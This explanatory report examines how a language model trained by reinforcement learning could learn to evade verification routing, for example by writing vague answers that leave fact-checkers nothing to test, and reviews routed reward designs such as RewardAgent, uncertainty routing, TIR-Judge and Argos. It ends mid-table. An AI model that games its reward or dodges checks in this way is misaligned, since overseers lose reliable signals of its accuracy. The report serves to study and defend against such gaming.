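# Policies that learn to evade verification routing during reinforcement learning

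## How a routed reward model scores a response

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, a program called the reward model scores its responses, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some properties of a response, such as whether its facts are right or its code runs, need strict checks that use a search engine or a program interpreter. These checks are slow and expensive, so some systems use verification routing, in which a component called a router decides which checks to run. Routing evasion would occur if the language model learned, from the scores alone, to write in ways that keep a strict check from running or leave it nothing to test, without writing better responses.

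The policy is the language model being trained. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places this stage after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and after the training of the reward model.

### One prompt, two answers

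Suppose the policy writes two responses to the prompt "In fewer than thirty words, say when the Sydney Opera House opened." One reads "The Sydney Opera House opened to the public in October 1968." The other reads "The Sydney Opera House opened after a long and eventful period of construction." A user could fairly complain about either response, because the first makes a specific claim that is false (the building opened in October 1973) and the second contains nothing false but does not answer the question.

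Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. The standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response beats the other, and training adjusts the scores until those probabilities fit the recorded choices. The resulting score therefore reflects what the judges tended to prefer. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) points out that such models often give higher scores to long, detailed responses and don't adequately account for whether the facts are correct.

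*One Bias After Another* (2026) offers some evidence about pairs like the Opera House one. Ideally, it argues, a wrong answer that admits uncertainty should score at least as high as a wrong answer stated flatly, but every reward model it tested significantly favoured the flat one. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. The Opera House sentence is vague but expresses no doubt, so these results apply to it only loosely. Even so, the base reward, meaning the score from the general preference model, may well be higher for the false date than for the empty sentence.

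A verifier, by contrast, tests one property of a response, often with outside help. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives the examples of running unit tests on code and comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar check for mathematics, in which the policy must put its final answer in a fixed format and a rule compares it with the known solution. For the Opera House prompt, a line of code can count the words, but checking the date requires a lookup. The lookup shows that 1968 is wrong, but the other response contains no date to check.

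Verifiers are added to counter reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. When the DeepSeek team trained a policy with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. They responded by limiting preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, and they used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks. Their report shows both curves but gives little detail on how the responses changed, so it is better evidence that hacking happens than of what form it takes.

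Under a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, summarized in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), a proxy reward is "unhackable" relative to the true reward if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. A single score for a whole response will rarely meet this standard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the evaluator compresses many different behaviours into the same score, and that optimization pushes the policy into the regions where the score stays high but the real value drops. This can happen without any planning by the policy. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an error that is rare in the original model may become common because selection or training keeps favouring the responses that contain it.

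### Comparing responses within a group

How training uses the scores matters here, because a reward has no effect in isolation. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one prompt the algorithm samples a group of G responses from the current policy, gives each a reward r, and computes for each an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

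A response's advantage is how far its reward is from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. The advantage is positive if the reward is above the average, negative if it is below, and zero for every response if all the rewards are equal (*NGRPO*, 2025). Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, and *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16.

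If four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Adding 1 to every reward raises the mean by 1 and leaves the advantages unchanged. A verifier that gives every response in a group the same score therefore has no effect on what the policy learns from that group. If all the Opera House responses stay under thirty words, the word-count check doesn't affect their advantages, whatever its weight.

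This also means that training can reinforce a poor response. A false date, or a sentence with no date, only has to score above its group's average.

### RewardAgent

The clearest published example of a routed reward is RewardAgent, which a group at Tsinghua University released in February 2025. Peng and colleagues presented it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The total reward for a response y to an instruction x is

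$$r(x,y) = \lambda \cdot r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \cdot a_i(x,y)$$

The first term is the base reward, weighted by λ. Each aᵢ is the score from one verifier (the paper's term is "verification agent"), and wᵢ is that verifier's weight. Aₓ is the set of verifiers that the router selects based only on the instruction x. The policy therefore cannot change which verifiers run by rewording its response, although it can still change what they find to test.

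The system uses ArmoRM, an existing preference model, for the base reward and a general-purpose language model for the other parts. One version uses GPT-4o mini. Another uses the open model Llama3-8B Instruct, with a separate coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, for the part that writes programs.

The router is a language model with a short prompt that describes the two available checks. It selects the checks that the instruction needs. A constraint check applies if the instruction sets extra requirements on the output, such as length, keywords or format. A factuality check applies if the response could contain claims about facts or world knowledge. The router never sees the response, so it has to predict this from the instruction alone. The prediction is easy for the Opera House prompt, and a competent router should select both checks. It is harder for a wedding toast, because most toasts contain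 no checkable facts but a few contain several.

Once selected, the factuality agent compares two responses at a time. Earlier tools such as FactScore split a response into single facts and look up each one, which takes a great many search queries. Peng and colleagues save most of these by checking only the points on which two responses disagree. Their agent has four stages:

1. Difference proposal. The model lists the main contradictions between the two responses, or returns an empty list if it finds none.
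2. Query generation. For each contradiction it writes a search query that could settle the matter.
3. Evidence generation. A search engine answers the query, or the language model answers from its own stored knowledge.
4. Verification. The model rereads both responses beside the evidence and gives each a score for factual accuracy.

In principle, this works well when one response says 1968 and another says 1973. The agent finds the conflict over the year, looks up the opening date and marks down the false response. If the vague sentence replaces the correct one, the first stage may find no conflict, because a long period of construction does not contradict 1968.

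The factuality agent's scoring scale and pairwise design would both matter to anyone who wanted to train against it. The paper's text describes an integer score from 0 to 1, but the printed prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, and the paper gives no conversion between the two. On a ten-point scale, factuality could outweigh every other term in the sum. The agent also compares responses in pairs. A GRPO group of sixteen responses contains 120 pairs, and the paper describes no shortcut for scoring a group of that size.

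The constraint agent first extracts the explicit hard constraints from the instruction, here "fewer than thirty words". It then writes a small Python function for each constraint that takes the response and returns true or false. If a function crashes, the agent sends the error message and the faulty code back to the model for a corrected version. It then runs the functions and averages the results, so a response that meets two of four constraints scores 0.5. The base reward covers softer requirements, such as a friendly tone.

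The last component, the judger, adds up the scores. The published system uses a plain sum, with λ and all the weights set to 1.0. The paper mentions that the weights could vary with the instruction but leaves that for later work.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base reward is 0.8 for the false date and 0.6 for the vague sentence, and that factuality scores run from 0 to 1. Both responses pass the word count check and gain 1. The factuality agent gives the false date 0, for a total of 1.8. The vague sentence totals 1.6 plus the agent's score for a response without a date, so it ranks higher only if that score is above 0.2.

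### How well the router chooses

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on benchmarks in which each item has an instruction and two responses, one better than the other. Accuracy is the share of items on which the better response gets the higher score, so guessing would give about 50%. They used parts of two existing benchmarks that involve factual correctness, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They built a third, IFBench, from 444 instructions with three to five constraints each.

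Adding verifiers raised average accuracy across the benchmarks from 56.5% for ArmoRM alone to 63.2% for the Llama version of RewardAgent and 72.5% for the GPT-4o mini version. On the hard part of RM-Bench, ArmoRM scored 34.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so something other than correctness was driving its scores there. The GPT-4o mini version reached 60.2% on the same items. The staged procedure also improves accuracy more than a second score alone would. Replacing the factuality agent with a single direct score from the same language model lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.1% to 54.0%.

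To measure how much the router reduces accuracy, the researchers also chose the verifier by hand. They called the factuality agent for everything in RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the constraint agent for everything in IFBench.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini, router | GPT-4o mini, by hand | Llama3-8B, router | Llama3-8B, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 73.1 | 76.7 | 66.4 | 79.5 |
| JudgeBench | 68.2 | 70.1 | 52.9 | 73.1 |
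| IFBench | 75.5 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 68.5 |

Using the router instead of hand-picked verifiers lowers the score by two to four points with GPT-4o mini, a respectable result for a component that reads only the instruction. With the smaller Llama model, the loss reaches 13 points on RM-Bench and 20 on JudgeBench. The Llama version outscores the GPT-4o mini version on both benchmarks when the verifiers are hand-picked. The paper concludes that the router has much room for improvement, which seems right. But these figures do not measure how often the router errs, and the paper does not separate missing checks from unnecessary ones. The hand-picked setting, which the paper calls the "oracle setting", is also cruder than that name suggests, because it assigns one verifier to a whole benchmark regardless of what each prompt needs.

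The paper gives two reasons for routing. First, it reduces computation, because each skipped verifier saves several language model calls and perhaps a search, though the paper does not report how much this saves overall. Second, it limits accumulated error, because every verifier makes mistakes and an irrelevant one contributes nothing else. The hand-picked results are consistent with the second reason, since a single suitable verifier did better than the router's selection. Searching for evidence can also add noise. When the factuality agent used a search engine instead of the model's stored knowledge, the average for the GPT-4o mini version dropped from 72.5% to 70.3%, which the paper tentatively attributes to irrelevant search results.

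Running every check on every response would remove one way for a policy to evade verification, but it could also make the reward less accurate, so it is not obviously the safe choice.

### What selection and fixed pairs can test

Benchmarks use responses that somebody wrote in advance. Peng and colleagues went further and used RewardAgent to improve a policy's output, in two ways.

Best-of-n selection samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. With 32 responses per prompt, RewardAgent picked better answers than ArmoRM on a set of trivia questions and two tests of instruction following, and hand-picked verifiers improved the results further. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of response pairs, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. To create the pairs, a 7-billion-parameter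 model generated eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, and the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest. Before DPO, the model answered 54.8% of the trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 51.6% after training on ArmoRM's pairs and rose to 55.3% after training on RewardAgent's. On IFEval, a test of verifiable instructions, the model scored 58.2% with RewardAgent's pairs and 52.7% with ArmoRM's.

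These are good results for the design. They provide very little evidence about evasion, because in neither test does the policy keep generating new responses and learning from the reward's scores. The paper uses DPO because reinforcement learning takes so much computing power. That is a fair reason, but it leaves untested whether a policy would find the weak points of its reward if it had time.

Selection is also vulnerable to reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that picking the best of more and more candidates can help only up to a threshold, after which the true reward declines. But selection can only choose among responses that the policy already writes. If one response in a thousand evades a check, a sample of 32 will contain such a response only about 3% of the time. Under GRPO, an evasive response that scores above its group's average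 becomes a little more likely after each update, so it appears in more groups and is reinforced more often. DPO has a limit similar to selection's, because its pairs come from the model as it was before training. *DeepSeekMath* shows how much this limit can matter in mathematics. Training on samples from the current policy and training on samples from the initial model gave similar results early on. Later, training on the current policy's samples did much better, as the policy's responses moved away from where they had started. In that case they moved towards correct solutions, but nothing in the algorithm restricts them to that direction.

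Researchers have since used designs of this kind in reinforcement learning. *RLAR* (2026) describes an agent that supplies the reward for training policies on many tasks by turning existing reward models into callable tools and writing its own checking code. Some designers already expect vague wording to cause problems, and *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, penalizes systematic hedging. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy online against a router that reads the response and also tracked whether the policy learned to avoid the checks. The question is whether a language model trained long enough against a routed reward will learn to leave the date out of the Opera House sentence, because a response with nothing for the strict checks to verify scores better than one that risks being wrong.

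## Where a response can influence which checks it receives

A policy can influence which checks its response receives only through a component that reads the response. RewardAgent uses prompt-only routing, in which the router reads the instruction but not the response. In response-dependent routing, the router reads the response or a number computed from it, so a change in wording can change which verifiers run.

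Designers have a good reason to let the router read the response. For a prompt such as the wedding toast, a router that sees only the prompt must either run a fact check that usually finds nothing or skip one that is occasionally needed. A router that reads the finished toast can call the fact checker only when the toast makes a factual claim. However, the router's choice then depends on text that training keeps changing.

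Prompt-only routing also makes reward totals comparable within a GRPO group. All the responses in a group answer the same prompt, so the same verifiers score them and their totals contain the same terms. With response-dependent routing, one response's total may include a fact checker's score while another's includes a default value, but GRPO's advantage formula still compares the totals as if they measured the same thing.

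By the third or fourth turn of a conversation, the prompt usually includes the policy's own earlier replies, so even a prompt-only router would read some text that the policy wrote. This can't happen in RewardAgent's formula, which covers one instruction and one response.

### What RewardAgent's verifiers read

Even with prompt-only routing, the factuality agent can miss the vague Opera House sentence, because leaving out a date doesn't contradict anything. Its first-stage prompt, which Peng and colleagues print in their appendix, makes this more likely. It calls for only the most significant differences, and it includes both answers but not the user's question, so the language model cannot tell that the user wanted a date.

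This stage also misses errors that two responses share. If both say 1968, nothing prompts the agent to look up the year. When all sixteen responses in a GRPO group say 1968, this does not change the advantages, because even a perfect fact checker would give them equal scores. The missed error matters when only some responses make it. If fifteen say 1968 and one offers the vague sentence about a long period of construction, a checker that looked up every claim would mark down the fifteen, but RewardAgent's may find no contradiction in any pair. The false responses would then keep any lead their base reward gives them.

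RewardAgent has no stated rule for the unchecked score, which replaces a verifier's score when the verifier does not run or finds nothing to test. The prompt for the last stage asks for a score from 1 to 10, but neither it nor the paper's text covers a response without claims. The paper also doesn't explain whether that stage still runs when the first one finds no contradictions. If it does, a language model could justify a 10 for the vague sentence, because nothing in it is false, or a low score, because it gives no date. The missing rule probably did little harm on benchmarks whose response pairs differ in correctness. Anyone who trained a policy against the agent would have to add a rule, because the same default would apply to every vague response the policy learned to write.

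The constraint agent gives the policy less opportunity to avoid checks, because it writes its tests from the instruction and every response has a word count. The policy could exploit a crude function, for instance by joining words with hyphens if the code counts the spaces between them, but that would be ordinary reward hacking, since the check still runs and still has a word count to test.

### Sending unfamiliar comparisons to a stronger judge

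In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a router whose decisions depend on the response. A preference model that needs little compute scores most comparisons. The router sends the comparisons least like that model's training data to DeepSeek-R1, which judges them instead.

The low-compute model takes a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and estimates how much better y₁ is than y₂. It works on pairs because scores for single responses have no fixed zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Two reward models could therefore give very different scores and still predict the same preferences, so a gap between their scores would be a poor sign of uncertainty. The difference between two responses' scores avoids this problem because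 the constant cancels.

Xu and colleagues built the preference model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human judgements. The network turns each comparison into a list of 4,096 numbers. A final layer converts this list into a vector of features, φ, and from those features computes a raw score, g, for how much better the first response is. The uncertainty is

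$$u(x, y_1, y_2) = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

The matrix Σ summarizes the training data. The product φᵀΣφ is small if the training set contains many comparisons with similar features and large if it contains few. The constant λ, which is 10 in these experiments, controls how strongly this product affects the uncertainty u. The uncertainty is close to 1 for a familiar comparison and grows with distance from the training data. The model's final estimate is g/u, so it is also closer to zero for unfamiliar comparisons.

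Two answers can be close in quality without being unfamiliar. When two answers of a common type are equally good, g is near zero but u is low, so the router leaves them with the weaker judge. It is designed this way because a stronger judge can do little to separate answers that are really tied.

If u is at or below a chosen threshold, training uses the estimate that takes less compute. If u is above it, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses to the prompt on six criteria, including correctness and verbosity, and the result is a win, loss or tie, which becomes a difference of 2, −2 or 0. A response's advantage is the average of its differences from the other responses to the same prompt. This method, RLOO, resembles GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

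### What the training runs found

The policy also started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It wrote four responses to each of 19,456 prompts, which makes six pairs per prompt and about 117,000 pairs in all. As a control, Xu and colleagues repeated the training with random routing. In those runs the system counted the pairs above the threshold in each batch, then sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

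The table gives results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Each score is the percentage of contests the trained policy won against an older version of GPT-4, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Threshold | Pairs above threshold, uncertainty routing | Arena-Hard | Pairs above threshold, random routing | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 7,668 (6.6%) | 28.9 | 7,523 (6.4%) | 26.5 |
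| 1.30 | 10,522 (9.0%) | 28.9 | 10,854 (9.3%) | 27.7 |
| 1.20 | 21,363 (18.3%) | 29.8 | 20,474 (17.5%) | 28.5 |

The model scored 24.5 before training and 28.1 after training with the cheap model alone. Uncertainty routing beat random routing at every threshold, and two of the three random runs did worse than using no judge. But the margins are small, and the confidence intervals, which extend about two points in each direction, overlap throughout. A second benchmark, AlpacaEval, shows the same ordering with even smaller gaps, and on a third, MT-Bench, the best uncertainty run ties with the best random run. Uncertainty is probably better than chance for deciding when to call the judge, but these runs don't establish this firmly.

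A falling share of judge calls during training would be the most direct sign of evasion, but the paper reports only totals and averages. The totals still allow a rough test. Under uncertainty routing, a policy could keep a pair away from the judge by making it look familiar. It could not do this under random routing, because a pair's own uncertainty did not affect whether the judge scored it. If the policy had learned to evade the judge on a large scale, the uncertainty runs should have fewer pairs above the threshold than the random runs, but they have 2% more, 3% fewer and 4% more in the three comparisons.

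This is only weak evidence against large-scale evasion in these runs, partly because the training was short. Each run had 76 batches of 256 prompts, and a total over all the batches could hide a decline near the end.

### Familiar mistakes

A policy could exploit this design because the router detects unfamiliar comparisons, but the cheap model also makes mistakes on comparisons that look familiar. Unfamiliar comparisons are still more error-prone on average, since Xu and colleagues found that the cheap model's accuracy falls as uncertainty rises.

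Many such mistakes can remain on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a bad response often has the more attractive style. The lower-compute model alone scored 44.9% there, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9% when it judged every pair. Routing with a threshold of 1.30 sent 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge, but accuracy on the hard part reached only 65.3%. The remaining 13.6-point gap comes from comparisons that stayed with the lower-compute model, on which the judge would have done better overall.

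In training, the same threshold sent only 9.0% of pairs to the judge, evidently because the policy's responses looked more familiar than the benchmark's. The lower-compute model decided the other 91% of comparisons.

A false date in an ordinary sentence could well be a familiar mistake, because "October 1968" and "October 1973" make almost identical sentences, and resemblance to the training data doesn't show which date is right. A policy could also reduce the number of comparisons that reach the judge by moving towards the style of the training data, with conventional phrasing and tidy structure. One response can't do this alone, because uncertainty is measured for the pair. But both responses in each pair come from the same policy, so a general shift in style would affect both.

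The router does protect against another form of reward hacking. If the policy drifted into strange text that the cheap model overrated, that model's uncertainty should rise and cause the router to call DeepSeek-R1. The remaining training pressure would favour errors in a familiar style, which are also harder for people to notice.

### Judges that choose their own tools

In some newer designs, one language model is both router and verifier. It reads the responses and decides while reasoning about them whether to use a tool. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023) introduced an early example, Themis, a reward model that calls external tools during step-by-step reasoning.

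Themis's successors also learn when to call a tool. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train TIR-Judge, which can run Python code up to three times before giving its verdict. In one example, the prompt asks for a letter written entirely in capitals that uses the character O at least forty times. TIR-Judge wrote code to check the two responses, found that both had enough Os but one contained lowercase text, and chose the other. A comparable model without the tool miscounted the Os in both responses and picked the wrong one.

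TIR-Judge's training also discourages unnecessary tool calls. A correct verdict normally earns the judge a reward of 1 if the output has the right format and any code runs without errors within the limit, and 0.1 otherwise. For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the format condition also requires that the judge use no tool, so a correct verdict that used code earns only 0.1.

This rule has some empirical support. A version trained without tools did slightly better than TIR-Judge on chat and safety questions, though worse on reasoning. But the judge has to learn to tell from the text it reads when code is worthwhile, and that text includes the responses. A policy trained against such a judge might learn that casual, conversational answers get fewer tests. There is no evidence either way, because the researchers tested TIR-Judge only on fixed benchmarks and in best-of-n selection,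 and left policy training for later. In any case, the judge couldn't look up when the Opera House opened, because its only tool is a code interpreter.

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for mathematics that is harder to evade by leaving out parts of a solution. Its forward agent breaks the solution into steps, decides where to run Python and checks that each step follows from the one before. Because the steps come from the solution, a policy might give this agent less to test by skipping a doubtful calculation. The backward agent works from the final answer back to the problem and checks that the solution meets every condition and includes the necessary proof, so it can count an omission as a fault.

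A similar check for the Opera House prompt would first test whether the response gives an opening date, so the vague sentence would fail before anyone searched for evidence. *AgentV-RL* used its verifier to select and revise solutions, so its results don't show how well this protection would work if a policy were trained against it.

### Argos

Microsoft Research's Argos is the closest published system to this case because it chooses checks based on the response while the policy is learning. In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) used Argos with GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples that give coordinates for the objects they mention. This practice, called visual grounding, lets a program test whether the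 reasoning refers to things that are in the picture.

Argos first extracts any coordinates, references to video segments, reasoning and final answer from a response. It then prompts a language model to select suitable scoring functions based on their descriptions. Argos calls the grounding tools only when the response refers to points or video segments, so a policy could avoid the grounding check by omitting the coordinates.

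For an image, the grounding check uses an object detector and a second model that traces the object's outline. The grounding score is the fraction of points in the response that fall inside the outline of the named object. A response with one easy point can therefore score as well as one with ten difficult points. If a response has no points, the formula divides by zero, so the score depends on how the software handles that error.

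How the software scores a response without points can affect whether the policy learns to include them. Argos gives a wrong final answer only its accuracy score, with no credit for good grounding. For a correct answer, the reward is a weighted average of accuracy and grounding, each with weight 1, and the consistency of the reasoning, with weight 0.1. If accuracy and consistency are perfect but half the points miss their objects, the reward is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/2.1, or about 0.76. If the software dropped the grounding term and its weight when there were no points, the same answer without points would earn 1, so the policy would gain by leaving out points it was unsure of. If the software counted missing grounding as zero, that answer would earn about 0.52, so the policy would do better to keep guessing.

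Tan and colleagues also tested what happens without the verifier. They started two training runs from the same model on a small set of image-counting problems, one with Argos and one that rewarded only the final answer. They then tested both on 1,500 examples of a different kind. Without Argos, grounding accuracy dropped rapidly and performance on the validation set also fell. From this small comparison, they make the strong claim in their abstract that models "invariably collapse to ungrounded solutions" without online verification.

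A related experiment with about 1,500 training examples suggests the effect on final answers is modest. Removing the reasoning reward and then the grounding reward lowered the score on HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, from 49.1 to 48.0. On CounterCurate, which asks about simple spatial relations, the score rose from 81.9 to 82.5.

In these experiments, the researchers removed the grounding check for every response. To evade routing, a policy would itself have to learn to write responses that don't trigger the check. The model had learned from examples to ground its reasoning, but the skill faded once the reward stopped supporting it. This suggests that a policy that learned to avoid the check would probably stop pointing accurately too.

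The run with Argos is also mildly reassuring, since grounding held up better even though the selection of checks depended on the response. But researchers can't tell from the points' accuracy alone whether the policy learned to point better, point less often or choose easier objects. They would also need to track the number of points per response and how often Argos called the grounding tools.

### The stages side by side

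A policy may also affect a learned router without removing any claims, since such routers can be sensitive to wording. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this sensitivity in routers that choose which language model answers a query. The last column of the table lists ways a response might influence which checks it receives. Most of these follow from the designs and have not yet appeared in an experiment.

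| Stage | What it reads | What a policy could change |
|---|---|---|
| RewardAgent's router | The instruction | Nothing, unless the prompt includes the policy's earlier replies |
| Base reward model | The prompt and the whole response | Its score, through style, length or confidence |
| RewardAgent's search for contradictions | Two responses, without the question | Whether there is a contradiction to look up |
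| RewardAgent's constraint tests | The instruction when writing the tests, the response when running them | Whether the response passes, but not which tests run |
| Uncertainty router | The prompt and two responses, reduced to one uncertainty score | Whether the pair looks familiar enough to skip DeepSeek-R1 |
| TIR-Judge | The prompt and the responses | Whether the judge considers code worthwhile |
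| AgentV-RL's forward agent | The problem and the solution | Which steps there are to test |
| AgentV-RL's backward agent | The problem and the solution, starting from the answer | Less by omission, because the problem sets the requirements |
| Argos's choice of scoring functions | Coordinates, video segments, reasoning and answer from the response | Whether the grounding tools run |
| Argos's grounding score | The points in the response and the image or video | How many points there are and how easy they are to place |

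## When avoiding a check raises the reward

A policy will learn to use one of these openings only if the responses that use it score above their group's average. That depends on how often the policy's claims are true, how much reward a response receives when no verifier tests it, and how much base reward it loses by being vague. The inequality below combines these quantities. It is original to this report, not a published result, and its numbers are invented.

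Suppose the policy makes one checkable claim, which is true with probability q, and the verifier gives +1 to a true claim and −1 to a false one. On average the claim earns q − (1 − q), which is 2q − 1. If the policy hedges instead, the verifier has nothing to test. The response then receives the unchecked score, d, and loses an amount h of base reward for being less specific. Avoiding the check pays when

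$$d - h > 2q - 1$$

With d = 0 and h = 0.1, this holds whenever q is below 0.45. A policy that gets opening dates right four times in ten would get an average reward of −0.2 for naming a year and −0.1 for writing the vague Opera House sentence. If it were right six times in ten, it would do better to name the year.

### The unchecked score

The result depends heavily on d. If a designer sets d to −1, the same as for a false claim, the vague sentence earns −1.1. That is less than even a certainly false claim earns, so avoiding the check never raises the reward. The same is true if a true claim earns 1 and a false or unchecked one earns 0. Making the claim then earns q on average, which can't be negative, while the vague sentence earns −0.1. Verifiers that only add reward therefore create less pressure to avoid the check than verifiers that penalize.

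But this protection comes from the default score, not from the absence of negative scores. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect under GRPO, so the incentive depends on where the unchecked score lies between the scores for a false claim and a true one. If a verifier gives 1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 when it finds nothing to test, avoiding the check raises the expected reward whenever q is below 0.4. In the earlier RewardAgent example, suppose a true date has the same base reward as the false one (0.8, against 0.6 for the vague sentence). A policy that gets the year right half the time would then gain from vagueness only if the vague sentence scored above 0.7 for factuality.

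Experiments with "I don't know" answers show how strongly the default reward affects training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with GRPO on factual questions, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. "I don't know" answers soon fell to nearly zero when they also earned −1, but persisted when they earned 0. On the question-answering benchmark CRAG, without search results, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on about 0.2% of questions when trained with −1 for abstaining and about 66% when trained with 0.

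The first reward removes the gain from avoiding the check, but it also removes the penalty for guessing. Under it, that Qwen model answered 64.5% of the questions wrongly and 35.3% correctly, compared with 8.7% and 24.9% under the second reward. Giving every unchecked response the lowest score may therefore prevent evasion but lead the model to invent dates.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive the special case where d and h are both zero. Abstaining then gives a higher expected reward when an attempted answer is right less than half the time. They also describe a design by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns a reward of 2t − 1. Without the base reward, the inequality gives a threshold of q = t, so the default sets the accuracy below which abstaining gives a higher expected reward.

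Raising the default on hard questions also raises the group's average, which reduces the advantage of the rare correct answers. When Pan and colleagues tried this, average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%. They ran each training configuration only once, so the drop could be noise, but it is consistent with the reduced advantage.

All these experiments reward an explicit admission of ignorance, which may be what a designer wants. The reward calculation is the same for a vague sentence that avoids a fact check, whether or not the vagueness is honest.

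### One group of eight responses

In another invented example, a group has eight responses, with d = 0 and h = 0.1. Two make true claims and earn +1, four make false claims and earn −1, and two hedge and earn −0.1. The mean is −0.275. Subtracting it gives advantages of +1.275 for the true claims, −0.725 for the false ones and +0.175 for the hedged responses. Training reinforces hedging here even though true claims score much higher. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.82, changes the sizes of these advantages but not their signs.

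Hedged responses have a positive advantage because their reward of −0.1 is higher than the average reward for a claim, which is −0.33 when two of the six claims are true. If four were true, the average would be +0.225 and the hedged responses would have an advantage of −0.325.

Wei and colleagues sort groups that contain abstentions in a similar way. They say a group favours abstention if all its other answers are wrong, and penalizes it if at least one is correct. During training, abstention rose in the first kind of group and fell in the second. But the second label is too broad. Pan and colleagues' formula for the group mean implies that, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, an abstention scores above the mean whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. A group with one correct answer and six wrong ones would therefore still favour abstention.

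If training repeated the Opera House prompt many times, hedging might gain only briefly. The true responses have the largest advantage, so the policy would give the right year more often. The group's average would then rise above −0.1, and hedging would start to lose. This correction is weaker when training covers thousands of different facts. Learning when the Opera House opened does not help the policy say when a bridge in another country opened, but a habit of leaving out dates works for both.

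Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that refusing to answer spread from hard questions to easy ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard questions in which answering every question would lose reward on average. The model's first token committed it to answering or refusing. On 500 held-out easy questions, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

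This is strong evidence that avoidance can spread to questions a policy could answer, at least when avoiding them takes a single token. Writing the vague Opera House sentence requires more than a one-token change, and Che and colleagues did not test free-text refusals.

Their analysis also shows that dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a designer's choice of penalty. In a group of seven refusals and one answer, the answer's advantage is about +2.65 if it scores above the refusals and −2.65 if it scores below them, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. Once refusals dominate, answering has a positive expected advantage only if the policy is right more than half the time, whatever threshold the designer intended.

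### Whether the claims improve in time

The inequality treats q as fixed, but training may also make the policy's claims more accurate. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this by rewarding one kind of answer without checking it. In their code task, a model sees a Python function and must say whether it is correct. If it says the function is buggy, it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns r only if a program confirms the failure. If it says the function is correct, it earns b with no check, even when the function is buggy.

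Let p be the share of the model's checkable answers that pass before training. In any group that contains both kinds of answer, the unchecked one has the higher expected advantage when b exceeds pr. This is the same comparison as the inequality above. If we shift every reward so that a false claim earns zero, a claim earns 2 with probability q and a hedge earns 1 + d − h, so pr/b becomes 2q/(1 + d − h). The claim has the higher expected reward when this ratio is above 1.

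Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven conditions: four with logic puzzles, two with code and one with school mathematics, where the unchecked option was "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the checkable answer on at most 20% of the items that called for it, and as surviving if it did so on at least 60%. The table shows, for each side of the threshold, the nearest ratio at which every run had the same outcome.

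| Condition | p before training | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
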